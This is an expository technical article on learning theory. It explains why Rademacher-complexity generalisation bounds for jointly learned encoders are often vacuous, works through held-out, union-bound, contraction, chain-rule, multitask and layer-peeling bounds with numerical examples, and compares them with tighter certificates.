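# Rademacher-complexity bounds for learned encoders: why they are often vacuous, and which tighter generalisation tools replace them

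## What it means to certify a learned encoder

A generalisation bound is a limit, computed from data, on how far a trained model's error on new examples can exceed its error on the examples at hand. Theorists have derived such bounds since the 1970s, first for simple classifiers and later for neural networks. Many of them use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models a training procedure can choose from can match random plus and minus signs. For modern networks these bounds often exceed 100% error, which makes them useless for certifying a model's error. Other methods give tighter bounds, and the best now certify real image classifiers to within a percentage point or two of their measured error.

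The models considered here consist of an encoder and a head. The encoder φ maps an input x to a feature vector φ(x). The head, usually a linear predictor with weights w, turns those features into a prediction, for instance the sign of w·φ(x). In an image classifier, the encoder is nearly the whole network and the head is its last layer. The encoder is "learned" because training determines it, often using the same labelled examples that fitted the head, and this causes most of the difficulty in certifying it.

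A loss measures how wrong a single prediction is. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. The risk R(h) of a predictor h is its average loss over the whole distribution that produces the data, which can't be computed because the distribution is unknown. The empirical risk R̂(h) is the average loss on the available sample, and the generalisation gap is R(h) − R̂(h). If the gap and the empirical risk are both small, the risk is small too. A small gap alone isn't enough, since predicting by coin toss also has a gap of about zero.

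A certificate is a computable number that lies above the risk with a stated probability 1 − δ, called the confidence level, over the draw of the sample. A bound on the error rate is vacuous when it is no better than what we knew without data, which means it is 100% or more, or 50% or more for two equally common classes.

In the running example, a practitioner has 50,000 independent examples, each labelled +1 or −1. The inputs and the encoder's feature vectors have norm (length) at most 1. The head is linear with norm 10, so its score w·φ(x) lies between −10 and 10. The margin of an example is its label times its score. It is positive when the prediction is right, and the practitioner wants it to be at least 1. The confidence level is 95%, so δ = 0.05.

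### A certificate from fresh data

The easiest predictor to certify is one that somebody fixed before seeing the data. Call it h and draw m new examples. The loss on each is 0 or 1, the m losses are independent, and each has average R(h). The empirical risk therefore behaves like the share of heads in m tosses of a biased coin whose bias is the unknown risk. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how far such a share can fall below its true value:

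Pr[ R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ t ] ≤ exp(−2mt²)

Set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

For 10,000 fresh examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is √(ln(1/δ)/20,000) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points, so a classifier that gets 8% of those examples wrong has a certificate of 9.2%. Langford (2005) derives this one-sided form in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* and urges researchers to report it routinely. In *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) uses ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ), which makes the term 1.4 points. Sharper formulas exist, especially for error rates near zero.

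The formula does not include the number of parameters or the architecture, so a linear rule and a network with a billion weights get the same 1.2 points. The 95% refers to the draw of the examples. If many people each drew their own 10,000 and did this calculation, at most one in twenty would get a bound below the true risk.

Langford points out that the test examples must be ones the learner did not use, and that for some learning problems training on them would have improved the model a great deal. In the running example, setting 10,000 aside leaves 40,000 for training.

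### Why the training data need a different argument

The same formula is not valid for training error, so it cannot be used without the split. With m = 50,000 it would add only 0.55 points to the training error. Suppose the predictor is a lookup table that stores every training example with its label, answers correctly on those examples and guesses on all others. Its training error is zero, so the formula would bound its risk at 0.55%. If fresh inputs hardly ever repeat the stored ones, its actual risk on a balanced two-class problem is about 50%.

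Hoeffding's inequality itself is sound here. For any one predictor, it guarantees that misleading samples, those on which the predictor looks much better than it is, turn up at most 5% of the time. Nagarajan stresses that the inequality does not identify these samples, and each predictor has its own. The guarantee holds for a lookup table built from someone else's data, because the practitioner's sample was not used to build it. But a table built from the practitioner's own sample always has that sample among its misleading ones. Training picks the predictor by looking at the data, so the 5% guarantee for each separate predictor does not carry over to the trained one.

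The simplest remedy, according to *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020), is to bound the gap for every predictor in the hypothesis class at once, an approach called uniform convergence. The hypothesis class is the set of predictors the bound must cover, here every head composed with every encoder that training could have produced. If the gap is small for all of them, it is small for the one that training produces, however training chose it.

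When the class is finite, with K members, the argument takes two lines. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. So demand that Hoeffding's inequality fail for each predictor with probability at most δ/K. The total chance of any failure is then at most δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ every predictor in the class satisfies

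R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

where n is the size of the training sample. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes ln K as the price of searching over the class. The price is low at first, because a logarithm grows so slowly. Going from one predictor to a million raises the added term in the running example from 0.55 to 1.30 points.

Little of that increase is slack in the proof. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and a million predictors guess independently. Each has a true risk of exactly 50%, and its empirical risk on 50,000 examples has a standard deviation of 0.22 points. The lowest empirical risk among the million will typically be about 1.1 points below 50% by chance. Any valid bound has to add at least that much, and the union bound adds 1.3 points.

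A computer stores each weight of a neural network in a fixed number of bits, so strictly speaking the class of networks with a given architecture is finite. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) show in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* that with d weights of 64 bits each, the number of predictors K is at most 2^(64d), so ln K is at most about 44d.

| Predictors the bound must cover | Points added to the training error |
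|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 0.55 |
| A million | 1.30 |
| Every 64-bit linear head on 512 features | 47.7 |
| Every 64-bit setting of 11.7 million weights | about 7,200 |

The last row is the size of ResNet-18, a small image network by current standards. The bound passes 100% at roughly 2,250 weights. Even for the head alone, on a feature vector of the length ResNet-18 produces, the bound is barely below the 50% error of random guessing.

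Counting predictors is crude because it treats two networks that differ in the last bit of one weight as separate, although they agree on practically every input. Langford notes that in the extreme case where all the classifiers in a class are the same, the right bound is the one for a single fixed classifier. One fix is to cover the class with small balls of near-identical predictors and apply the union bound to their centres, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) does for infinite classes of networks. Rademacher complexity avoids counting altogether and instead measures how the class behaves on the sample.

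No such refinement helps if the class contains a predictor with low training error and high risk. A bound that holds for every member must be at least as large as that predictor's generalisation gap, even if training would never select it. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* states that one can explicitly construct such a predictor for realistic networks. One could shrink the class to the predictors that the training algorithm produces from realistic data, but describing that set means analysing the path of gradient descent through a deep network, which is hard.

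The union bound also applies when one test set is used several times. Someone who compares 20 finished models on the same 10,000 fresh examples and reports the best should set K = 20, which raises the added term from 1.2 to 1.7 points. This correction fails if each new model depends on how the previous ones scored, because the list of 20 is then no longer fixed in advance. The practical damage may be modest, even though the guarantee is lost. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than one hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly score themselves against the same held-out set, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

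### How the encoder met the data

How large a class the bound must cover depends on what the encoder saw before the practitioner computes anything.

If the encoder was trained on other data and then frozen, it is a fixed function relative to the labelled sample. Only the head depends on the sample, so the bound only has to cover the possible heads, however large the encoder is. Alternatively, the practitioner can build the head from part of the sample and test it on the rest.

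More often, training adjusts the encoder and head together on the labelled sample. The hypothesis class then contains every combination of the two, and the model could act as a lookup table, since a large encoder can store a great deal about its training set. Much of the literature on vacuous bounds concerns this situation.

An encoder trained without labels falls in between. If its unlabelled data are separate from the labelled sample, it counts as frozen. If they include the sample's inputs, the encoder depends on those inputs, so the losses on them are no longer losses on fresh draws. For instance, the encoder might map just those inputs to distinctive parts of the feature space, making their labels easy for a head to memorise. *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably* (Bansal, Kaplun and Barak, 2020) still bounds the gap independently of the encoder's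 complexity, under extra assumptions about how the training procedure responds to wrong labels. Anyone who downloads an encoder trained on scraped data therefore needs to know whether the scrape included the evaluation inputs.

*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) certifies classifiers on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. For a nearest-neighbour rule on features from a frozen ResNet-18 encoder trained on other images, the certificate is 20.1% and the measured error is 18.0%, a gap of 2.1 points. A better frozen encoder, DINOv2, lowers the certificate to 1.4%. When a ResNet-18 is trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and the whole network is certified, the gap is 8.0 points, which is still among the tightest results for networks trained in the ordinary way.

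### What every certificate assumes

All of these results require the examples to be drawn independently from a single distribution, and they bound the risk on that same distribution. Langford calls this the only unverifiable assumption in the theory and illustrates it with weather records, where well-separated days are roughly independent but neighbouring days are not. 10,000 correlated examples can carry much less information than the 10,000 independent examples assumed in the formula.

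The other way the assumption can fail is distribution shift, when the model is used on data from a different process. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, gives the example of a hospital that replaces an imaging device. A diagnostic model may suddenly get worse, and testing it on old scans will not reveal this. A certificate computed from old scans remains mathematically correct, but it applies to a kind of scan the hospital no longer takes.

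Göring and colleagues' theorem requires labelled draws from whichever distribution it certifies, so it doesn't support their claim that the certificate extends to distribution shift. They base the claim on ImageNet-V2, a later re-collection of test images for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet benchmark. The best frozen encoder has a certificate of 23.1% on ImageNet and 43.0% on ImageNet-V2, but the 43.0% is an ordinary certificate for ImageNet-V2 and could not have been derived from ImageNet data. The difference between certificate and measured error also grows from 2.2 points to 5.5. They attribute this to the harder setting, but sample size explains it better, because they evaluate on a fifth of the images, which is only 2,000 of ImageNet-V2's 10,000.

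### Certifying and explaining

A certificate also doesn't explain why the model works. The held-out bound is very tight, but, as Nagarajan complains, it amounts to saying that the model does well on unseen data because it did well on unseen data. Nagarajan proposes that an explanation should use no more information than the learner had, which limits it to the training set. Nagarajan questions this rule later in the same thesis, but much of the work on norms and Rademacher complexity has followed it.

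Explaining generalisation and certifying an error rate also call for different standards of success. A bound of 7,000% can help explain generalisation if it rises and falls with the real gap, for example by shrinking as the training set grows or widening as the labels get noisier. It is useless for certifying an error rate, whatever its trend. Than and Phan (2025) try to address both aims in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. Their bound is non-vacuous for unmodified networks of up to 600 million parameters. It has one term for how the data spread over the input space and others for how the network behaves in each region, so one can see where a gap arises. A practitioner who only needs the number does not have to explain the gap, and may use fresh labels, unlabelled data or an encoder that somebody else trained.

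## Computing the Rademacher bound for an encoder and its classifier

If a class of predictors can match any labels at all, even labels made by coin flips, a low training error tells us nothing about the risk. Rademacher complexity measures how close a class comes to this. Attach to each of the n inputs a random sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For a predictor f, the average of σᵢ·f(xᵢ) is large when its outputs agree with the signs. Take the largest such average that any predictor in the class F achieves, then average over all the ways the signs could fall:

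Rad(F) = (1/n) · E sup_f Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ)

Here sup, the supremum, is the largest value over the class, and E is the average over the signs. The inputs stay fixed, so this is the *empirical* Rademacher complexity, which we can in principle compute from the sample. In *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) used this quantity to prove general risk bounds and showed how to bound it for classes, such as neural networks, that are built from simpler ones.

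### A small class worked by hand

Two inputs have only four sign patterns, so the whole calculation fits in a table. Each row adds one predictor to the class, and each entry is the highest average agreement between any predictor in the class and one sign pattern.

| Class | + + | + − | − + | − − | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Add "always −1" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
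| Add "+1 on the first input, −1 on the second" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Add "−1 on the first input, +1 on the second" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A single predictor has complexity 0, however elaborate it is, because on average it agrees with random signs as often as it disagrees. A class that can produce every pattern of signs on the sample has complexity 1, the maximum for predictors with outputs ±1.

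For the two constant predictors, the complexity is the average of |Σσᵢ|/n, or about 0.8/√n, so it shrinks as the sample grows and is 0.0036 at n = 50,000. A class that can still produce every pattern on 50,000 inputs has complexity 1, the same as on two inputs.

### The bound and where its constants come from

Now apply the definition to losses instead of predictions. Each predictor h has a loss between 0 and 1 on every example, and these loss functions form a class of their own. The theorem, as Maurer (2016) states it in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, is that with probability at least 1 − δ every h in the class satisfies

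R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2·Rad(losses) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

In the running example, the last term is 0.018. The lecture notes *Rademacher complexity* outline the standard proof, which starts from the largest gap in the class, G = sup_h (R(h) − R̂(h)).

Replacing one example changes G by at most 1/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any quantity with this property, G exceeds its expected value by more than √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ/2.

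The next step, symmetrisation, bounds the average of G using a second sample of n examples. The risk R(h) is the average of the empirical risk on that second sample, so the average of G is at most the average of the largest difference, over all h, between the two empirical risks. That difference is a sum of n terms, each comparing an example from one sample with its counterpart from the other. Because both examples come from the same distribution, swapping them flips the sign of their term without changing the average of the largest difference. We may therefore multiply each term by a random sign σᵢ. Splitting the difference into one part for each sample leaves two copies of the Rademacher complexity, which gives the factor 2.

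This gives the complexity averaged over samples, which the practitioner can't compute. Replacing one example changes the empirical complexity by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality also bounds the gap between the empirical and averaged complexities. This error counts twice because the complexity is multiplied by 2 in the bound. Adding the error from G gives a total of 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

### From the loss to the scores

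The complexity of the losses is awkward to compute because the 0–1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 as the score changes sign. The usual remedy is a margin loss, which is 1 when the margin (label times score) is zero or negative, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to γ, and stays at 0 beyond that. This loss is never below the 0–1 loss, so a bound on its average also bounds the error rate. Its average on the sample is at most the margin error, the share of training examples with margin below γ, because the loss is never above 1 and is 0 for margins of at least γ.

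The margin loss never changes faster than 1/γ per unit of score, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/γ. The contraction lemma makes use of this. If h₁, …, hₙ are fixed functions with Lipschitz constant L, then

E sup_f Σᵢ σᵢ hᵢ(f(xᵢ)) ≤ L · E sup_f Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ)

We remove the functions hᵢ one at a time. At each step, we hold every sign but one fixed and average over the two values of the remaining sign, choosing one predictor f for the plus and another, f′, for the minus. Then hᵢ appears only in the difference hᵢ(f(xᵢ)) − hᵢ(f′(xᵢ)), which is at most L·|f(xᵢ) − f′(xᵢ)|. Swapping f and f′ leaves the other terms unchanged, so we can assume that f(xᵢ) − f′(xᵢ) is nonnegative and drop the absolute value. The original expression is therefore at most the same expression with L·f(xᵢ) in place of hᵢ(f(xᵢ)). Since each example can have its own hᵢ, we can put its label into hᵢ, and the labels then disappear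 from the bound.

Put together, with probability at least 1 − δ every predictor f in the class satisfies

error rate ≤ margin error + (2/γ)·Rad(F) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Only Rad(F), the complexity of the scores, depends on the class.

### A frozen encoder

Suppose the encoder φ was trained on other data and only the head w is fitted to the sample. The class consists of the scores w·φ(x) for all heads of norm at most B. Let R be a limit on the norm of the feature vectors (a number, not to be confused with the risk R(h)). For given signs, Σσᵢ w·φ(xᵢ) equals w·(Σσᵢφ(xᵢ)). The best head points in the same direction as the vector Σσᵢφ(xᵢ), so

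Rad(F) = (B/n) · E‖Σᵢ σᵢ φ(xᵢ)‖

This is a random walk of n steps, each of length at most R. The square of its length is a sum of products σᵢσⱼ φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ). The products with i ≠ j average to zero, which leaves Σ‖φ(xᵢ)‖² ≤ nR². An average length can't exceed the square root of the average squared length, so the walk ends at most R√n from its start on average, and

Rad(F) ≤ BR/√n

In the running example, B = 10, R = 1 and √n ≈ 224, so the complexity is at most 0.045. With γ = 1, the bound adds 0.089 for the complexity and 0.018 for the confidence level, just under 11 percentage points, to the fraction of training examples with a margin below 1. If that fraction is 5%, the bound on the true error is just under 16%.

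This bound depends only on vector lengths, so for fixed lengths it is the same for 512 features or a million, whereas counting every 64-bit head on 512 features added 47.7 points. The square-root estimate is also nearly tight, because the average length of such a walk is always at least 1/√2 of it. Replacing R√n with √Σ‖φ(xᵢ)‖², which uses the actual feature norms, can tighten the bound a little.

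Holding out 10,000 examples would add only 1.2 points, so the Rademacher bound is looser, but it lets the head train on all 50,000 examples.

The practitioner also has to set B and γ before fitting the head. Only the ratio B/γ matters, since doubling the head's weights and the margin together leaves the bound unchanged. The practitioner can choose the ratio after fitting by applying the theorem to every whole-number ratio k = 1, 2, 3, … and giving each one a share δ/(k(k+1)) of the allowed failure probability, so that the shares add up to δ. At a ratio of 10, this raises the confidence term from 1.8 points to 2.7.

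### The same head on a learned encoder

Now let training choose the encoder from a class Φ using the same sample. The head still has norm at most 10, the features still have norm at most 1, and the 50,000 examples are the same. The only change to the formula is a supremum over encoders:

Rad(F) = (B/n) · E sup_φ ‖Σᵢ σᵢ φ(xᵢ)‖

The supremum comes after the signs are drawn, so the encoder can be chosen to maximise the sum for each sign pattern. Suppose Φ contains, for every sign pattern, an encoder that sends each xᵢ to σᵢu, where u is a fixed unit vector. Then σᵢφ(xᵢ) = u for every example, so the steps of the walk all point the same way and add up to a length of 50,000 instead of 224.

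| | Frozen encoder | Encoder that can align with any signs |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of Σσᵢφ(xᵢ) | at most 224 | 50,000 |
| Complexity of the scores | 0.045 | 10 |
| 2/γ times the complexity | 0.089 | 20 |
| Confidence term | 0.018 | 0.018 |

A bound of 20 on an error rate is vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Much of the excess comes from the contraction lemma, which replaces the margin loss with a straight line of slope 1/γ. The margin loss never exceeds 1, but over scores from −10 to 10 the line spans 20 units when γ = 1.

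The bound is still vacuous without the contraction step. These encoders, together with a head along u, can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample. For given signs, the pattern that maximises the sum is wrong wherever σᵢ = +1 and right wherever σᵢ = −1. The average of σᵢ times the loss is then the share of plus signs, which is one half in expectation. The theorem doubles this, so it adds 100 percentage points to the training error. MLweb's *Error bounds for binary classification based on Rademacher averages* gives an equivalent form for classifiers with outputs ±1, which uses the complexity of the classifiers without the factor 2. In that form the complexity is 1, and so is the bound.

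This encoder is the lookup table from the previous section, except that its features contain the stored labels. Large networks can do something close to this, since they can fit random labels on their training inputs.

Computing ‖Σσᵢφ(xᵢ)‖ only for the encoder that training produced, and reporting 0.089 + 0.018 = 0.107, is invalid because training picked that encoder by looking at the sample. The fresh-data formula is invalid on training error for the same reason. An encoder that had memorised the sample would also get 0.107.

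The bound can be vacuous even if the class does not align perfectly. If the best encoder for a typical sign pattern makes the walk a fraction α of its maximum length, the complexity term is 20α. Even with no margin errors, the bound stays below 50% only if α is less than 0.024. A frozen encoder reaches about 0.0045 by chance, so choosing the encoder can lengthen the walk by a factor of at most about five before the bound reaches 50%.

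Choosing from a short list of encoders is much less of a problem. Suppose a practitioner tries 100 encoders, all trained on other data, and keeps the one that works best on the labelled sample. Applying the frozen bound to each with δ/100 in place of δ raises the confidence term from 0.018 to 0.027, and the total from 11 points to just under 12.

For an encoder with millions of adjustable weights, we need to bound the supremum itself. One way is to restrict the norms of the weight matrices and derive the bound layer by layer, as the next section does. Two more general tools treat the encoder and the head as separate blocks.

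### Vector contraction and the number of features

The contraction lemma above requires predictors with a single output. An encoder has many outputs, and a loss or a nonlinear head may depend on all of them. Maurer extends the lemma to this case. Let φₖ(x) be the k-th of p features, and let h₁, …, hₙ be fixed functions of the whole feature vector with Lipschitz constant L. Then

E sup_φ Σᵢ σᵢ hᵢ(φ(xᵢ)) ≤ √2 · L · E sup_φ Σᵢ Σₖ σᵢₖ φₖ(xᵢ)

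The inequality removes the functions hᵢ but requires a separate random sign for every feature of every example, so there are n×p signs instead of n. *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2023) uses the same inequality, with the same √2, for encoders that learn by comparing pairs of inputs.

The additional signs can make the bound much looser. Consider linear encoders φ(x) = Wx, where W has Frobenius norm at most 1 and the inputs have norm at most 1. Maurer bounds the right-hand supremum for these encoders by √(pn). If the head is a fixed linear function of norm 10, we can bound the left-hand side directly by 10√n, which does not depend on p. For 512 features, the vector-contraction bound is therefore √2·√512 = 32 times the direct bound. In the running example, this raises the complexity from 0.045 to 1.43 and its contribution to the bound from 9 points to 286.

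A linear head never needs this tool, because its scores are a single output and the exact formula applies. Maurer proves that for nonlinear heads, one can't in general keep one sign per example and bound everything by ‖Σσᵢφ(xᵢ)‖ as before. Take n inputs that are perpendicular unit vectors, and linear encoders that never lengthen a vector. Let the head return the length of the feature vector, a function with Lipschitz constant 1. For any signs, some encoder keeps the inputs with σᵢ = +1 and sends the others to zero. The head then outputs 1 for the inputs that were kept and 0 for the rest, so Σσᵢh(φ(xᵢ)) averages n/2 over random signs. But ‖Σσᵢφ(xᵢ)‖ never exceeds √n. With 50,000 inputs, n/2 is 25,000 and √n is about 224. The encoder has put the signs into the lengths of the features, which a nonlinear head can use but a linear one can't.

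The p in these formulas can also be the number of classes, when the vector is the list of class scores. In the worst case, the right-hand side of Maurer's inequality is the sum of the complexities of the separate scores, so it can be a thousand times larger for a thousand classes than for one. *$\ell_{\infty}$ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2019) replaces this sum with the complexity of the worst single score, multiplied by about the square root of the number of classes and by logarithmic factors. The result requires a loss that changes little when every score changes a little. The multi-class margin meets this condition because it moves by at most 2ε if no score moves by more than ε. For a thousand classes, the factor drops from 1,000 to about 32, before the logarithms.

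### The chain rule for Gaussian complexity

Vector contraction assumes fixed functions on top of the encoder, so it doesn't apply when training also chooses a nonlinear head and the supremum runs over both. *A chain rule for the expected suprema of Gaussian processes* (Maurer, 2014) gives a bound for this case in terms of separate properties of the encoders and the heads. It uses Gaussian complexity, which replaces the random signs with draws from a standard normal distribution. A bound on Gaussian complexity also bounds Rademacher complexity, which is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 times as large. *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions* (Xu and Tewari, 2021) also uses Gaussian complexity, because the decomposition it needs holds only for Gaussian complexity.

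Let Y be the set of all feature vectors that the encoders can produce on the sample, with one point of Y for each encoder, and let H be the class of heads. Writing G for Gaussian complexity before division by n, Maurer's chain rule is

G(H(Y)) ≤ C₁·L(H)·G(Y) + C₂·D(Y)·Q(H) + G(H(y₀))

The term with G(Y) is the complexity of the encoders multiplied by L(H), the largest Lipschitz constant of any head. D(Y) is the largest distance between two points of Y. Q(H) measures how well the differences between the heads' outputs at two points can match random noise, relative to the distance between those points. The last term is the complexity of the heads on top of one fixed encoder y₀, as in the frozen case. The encoders affect the heads' contribution to the bound only through the diameter D(Y), and the heads affect the encoders' contribution only through L(H).

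C₁ and C₂ are universal constants from a theorem on Gaussian processes. Maurer does not compute them, but describes them as rather large and considers them prohibitive for quantitative prediction. The result therefore helps show which quantities matter but cannot give a numerical guarantee.

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, prove a version with explicit constants and a more elementary argument. Choose a finite list of encoders such that every encoder in the class is within ε₁ of one on the list, measured on the sample. For each listed encoder, choose a finite list of heads that comes within ε₂ of every head on its features. The resulting pairs come within L·ε₁ + ε₂ of every combination of encoder and head. The number of pairs is at most the product of the lengths of the lists, so its logarithm is a sum, with one part for the encoder and one for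 the head. Standard inequalities convert complexities into list lengths and back again. Doing this at every scale of approximation adds a logarithmic factor. For a single task the result is

G(heads ∘ encoders) ≤ 4D/n² + 128·ln n · [ L·G(encoders) + max G(heads) ]

Each G includes the division by n, D is the largest root-mean-square difference between the scores of two predictors, and the maximum is over the features that any encoder in the class could produce. Existing results can bound every quantity in the formula.

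The constants are still far too large for the running example. Linear heads of norm 10 have Gaussian complexity of at most 0.045 on any fixed features. Multiplying this by 128·ln(50,000) ≈ 1,385 gives 62, and converting to the risk bound gives 155, or 15,500%, before counting anything for the encoder. A more general form of the theorem has a free parameter, and the best choice of it reduces the 155 to about 31. That is still worse than the 20 we got by placing no restriction on the encoders. For the head's contribution alone to fall below 50%, the sample would need nearly 900 million examples.

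The encoder's contribution also depends on the number of features, because G(encoders) contains a separate random draw for each one. For the linear encoders above, with 512 features, L·G(encoders) is about 1 in the running example, before multiplying by any constant. Maurer acknowledges that the result is useful for the two-layer model he analyses only when the intermediate representation has rather few dimensions.

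### Sharing one encoder among many tasks

The chain rule is more informative about how costs scale when several tasks share an encoder. Suppose there are T tasks with n examples each, and training fits one encoder to all of them and a separate head to each. The encoder now has to match random noise on nT examples at once, while each head still sees only n. In both versions of the chain rule, the error averaged over tasks has the form

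√( C_enc / nT ) + √( C_head / n )

up to constants and logarithms, where C_enc and C_head measure the complexity of the two classes. As T grows, the cost of the encoder vanishes and the cost of the heads stays. The two are equal when T = C_enc/C_head, which gives a rough answer to how many tasks it takes to pay for one encoder. Suppose we measure complexity by counting weights. ResNet-18 has 11.7 million, nearly all in the encoder, and a head on its 512 features has 512. More than 20,000 tasks would have to share the encoder before it cost each of them no more than its own head. Counting weights is crude, and other measures would give a different number, but the ratio is large for any big encoder with a small head.

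Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, prove a bound of this form for general encoders and heads. It bounds the *excess risk*, which is how much higher the learned predictors' risk is than that of the best predictors in the class. The best predictors' risk is unknown and the theorem leaves two constants unspecified, so it doesn't give a numerical certificate for the learned predictors' risk. The bound also applies to the average over tasks, so the excess risk on a single task may be much larger.

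Using the encoder on a new task is harder, because the new task may need features that the old ones did not. Maurer and colleagues assume that old and new tasks are random draws from one population of tasks. The number of tasks, T, then limits the guarantee, since a million examples from each of ten tasks are still a sample of only ten tasks. Their bound includes a term √(8 ln(4/δ)/T) that does not depend on n, the number of examples per task. For losses between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, this term is 0.59 with 100 tasks, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 14,000 tasks.

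Tripuraneni and colleagues consider this unsatisfactory, because in practice people transfer encoders successfully from a few tasks with many examples each. They drop the random draw of tasks and obtain an encoder term that shrinks as the total number of examples, nT, grows. This requires assuming that every task has the same distribution of inputs, that the class contains the true encoder and heads, and that the training tasks are *diverse*. Diversity means that an encoder which does well on the training tasks can't do badly on a new one. If no training task uses a particular feature, training can't distinguish the right encoder from one that gets that feature wrong, and performance on a new task that needs it will suffer. The bound divides the training-phase term by ν, a measure of diversity, so the guarantee is weak when the tasks vary little.

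When the assumptions hold and the training data are plentiful, logistic regression on r features, each a linear combination of d inputs, needs a number of examples proportional to r instead of d to learn a new task. With 10 features and 10,000 inputs, that is a thousandfold reduction.

The number of training tasks needed for diversity depends on the heads. With linear heads, the training tasks' weight vectors must span the feature space, which takes at least as many tasks as there are features. Xu and Tewari show that with single-layer nonlinear heads, the number of training tasks needed can grow exponentially with the number of features. They also show that a single task with many outputs can replace many tasks, which fits the common practice of training an encoder on one large classification problem. If the training tasks are diverse with linear heads, the new task can use a deeper head.

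Certifying a classifier built on someone else's encoder requires none of these assumptions, since the frozen bound holds whether or not the earlier tasks were diverse. If the encoder lacks the features needed for the new task, the head will fail to separate the training examples, and the high margin error will make the bound large.

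## Carrying the bound through the layers, and why it grows with depth and width

A learned encoder makes the Rademacher bound vacuous when it can line up its features with any pattern of random signs. To get a useful number, we have to limit the encoders, and the usual way is to limit the norms of their weight matrices. An encoder with L layers computes

φ(x) = ReLU(W_L · ReLU(W_{L−1} ⋯ ReLU(W₁x)))

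where ReLU, the activation function, replaces every negative entry of a vector with zero. Each row of a weight matrix holds the incoming weights of one neuron, and the width H is the number of neurons in a layer. We want to bound the average of sup_φ ‖Σσᵢφ(xᵢ)‖ using only the matrix norms and the inputs.

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The spectral norm is the largest of them. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, so it grows with the number of nonzero singular values. In the running example, let the encoder have nine layers of 512 neurons, and let each weight matrix have ten singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Each matrix then has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm √10 ≈ 3.16. No layer lengthens a vector, so the features still have norm at most 1. The head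 still has norm 10.

### Peeling off one layer

*Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) bounds the complexity of a deep network by peeling, which removes the layers one at a time. The last encoder layer has the form ReLU(W·g(x)), where g(x) is the output of the layers below it and W has Frobenius norm at most M.

The weights of a single neuron are a row wⱼ of W. Because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any c ≥ 0, we can pull the row's length ‖wⱼ‖ out of the activation. The neuron then contributes ‖wⱼ‖² · aⱼ² to the squared length of the sum, where aⱼ = Σσᵢ ReLU(uⱼ·g(xᵢ)) and uⱼ is wⱼ rescaled to length 1.

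The squared row lengths add up to at most M², so the total is largest when the row for the neuron with the largest |aⱼ| has length M and the other rows are zero. This leaves M · sup |Σσᵢ ReLU(u·g(xᵢ))|, where the supremum is over unit vectors u and lower layers g, and the number of neurons no longer appears.

To remove the absolute value, replace |z| with the sum of the positive parts of z and −z. Flipping all the random signs turns one into the other, so both have the same average, and this step costs a factor of 2. The contraction lemma then removes ReLU at no further cost, because its Lipschitz constant is 1. What remains is u·Σσᵢg(xᵢ), which is at most the length of Σσᵢg(xᵢ). Altogether,

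E sup ‖Σᵢ σᵢ φ(xᵢ)‖ ≤ 2M · E sup ‖Σᵢ σᵢ g(xᵢ)‖

The right-hand side has the same form with one layer fewer. After L such steps only the inputs are left, and their random walk has an average length of at most √n. For a head of norm B and layers with Frobenius norms M₁ to M_L,

Rad(F) ≤ 2^L · B · M₁M₂⋯M_L / √n

In the running example, the product of the Frobenius norms, including the head, is 10 × 10^4.5 ≈ 316,000. Dividing by √50,000 gives about 1,414, and the factor 2⁹ = 512 raises the complexity bound to about 724,000.

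Peeling is still a standard tool. *Data-Driven Deep MIMO Detection* (2026), which studies receivers for multi-antenna radio, applies it to a network made of smaller networks, once inside each small network and once across them.

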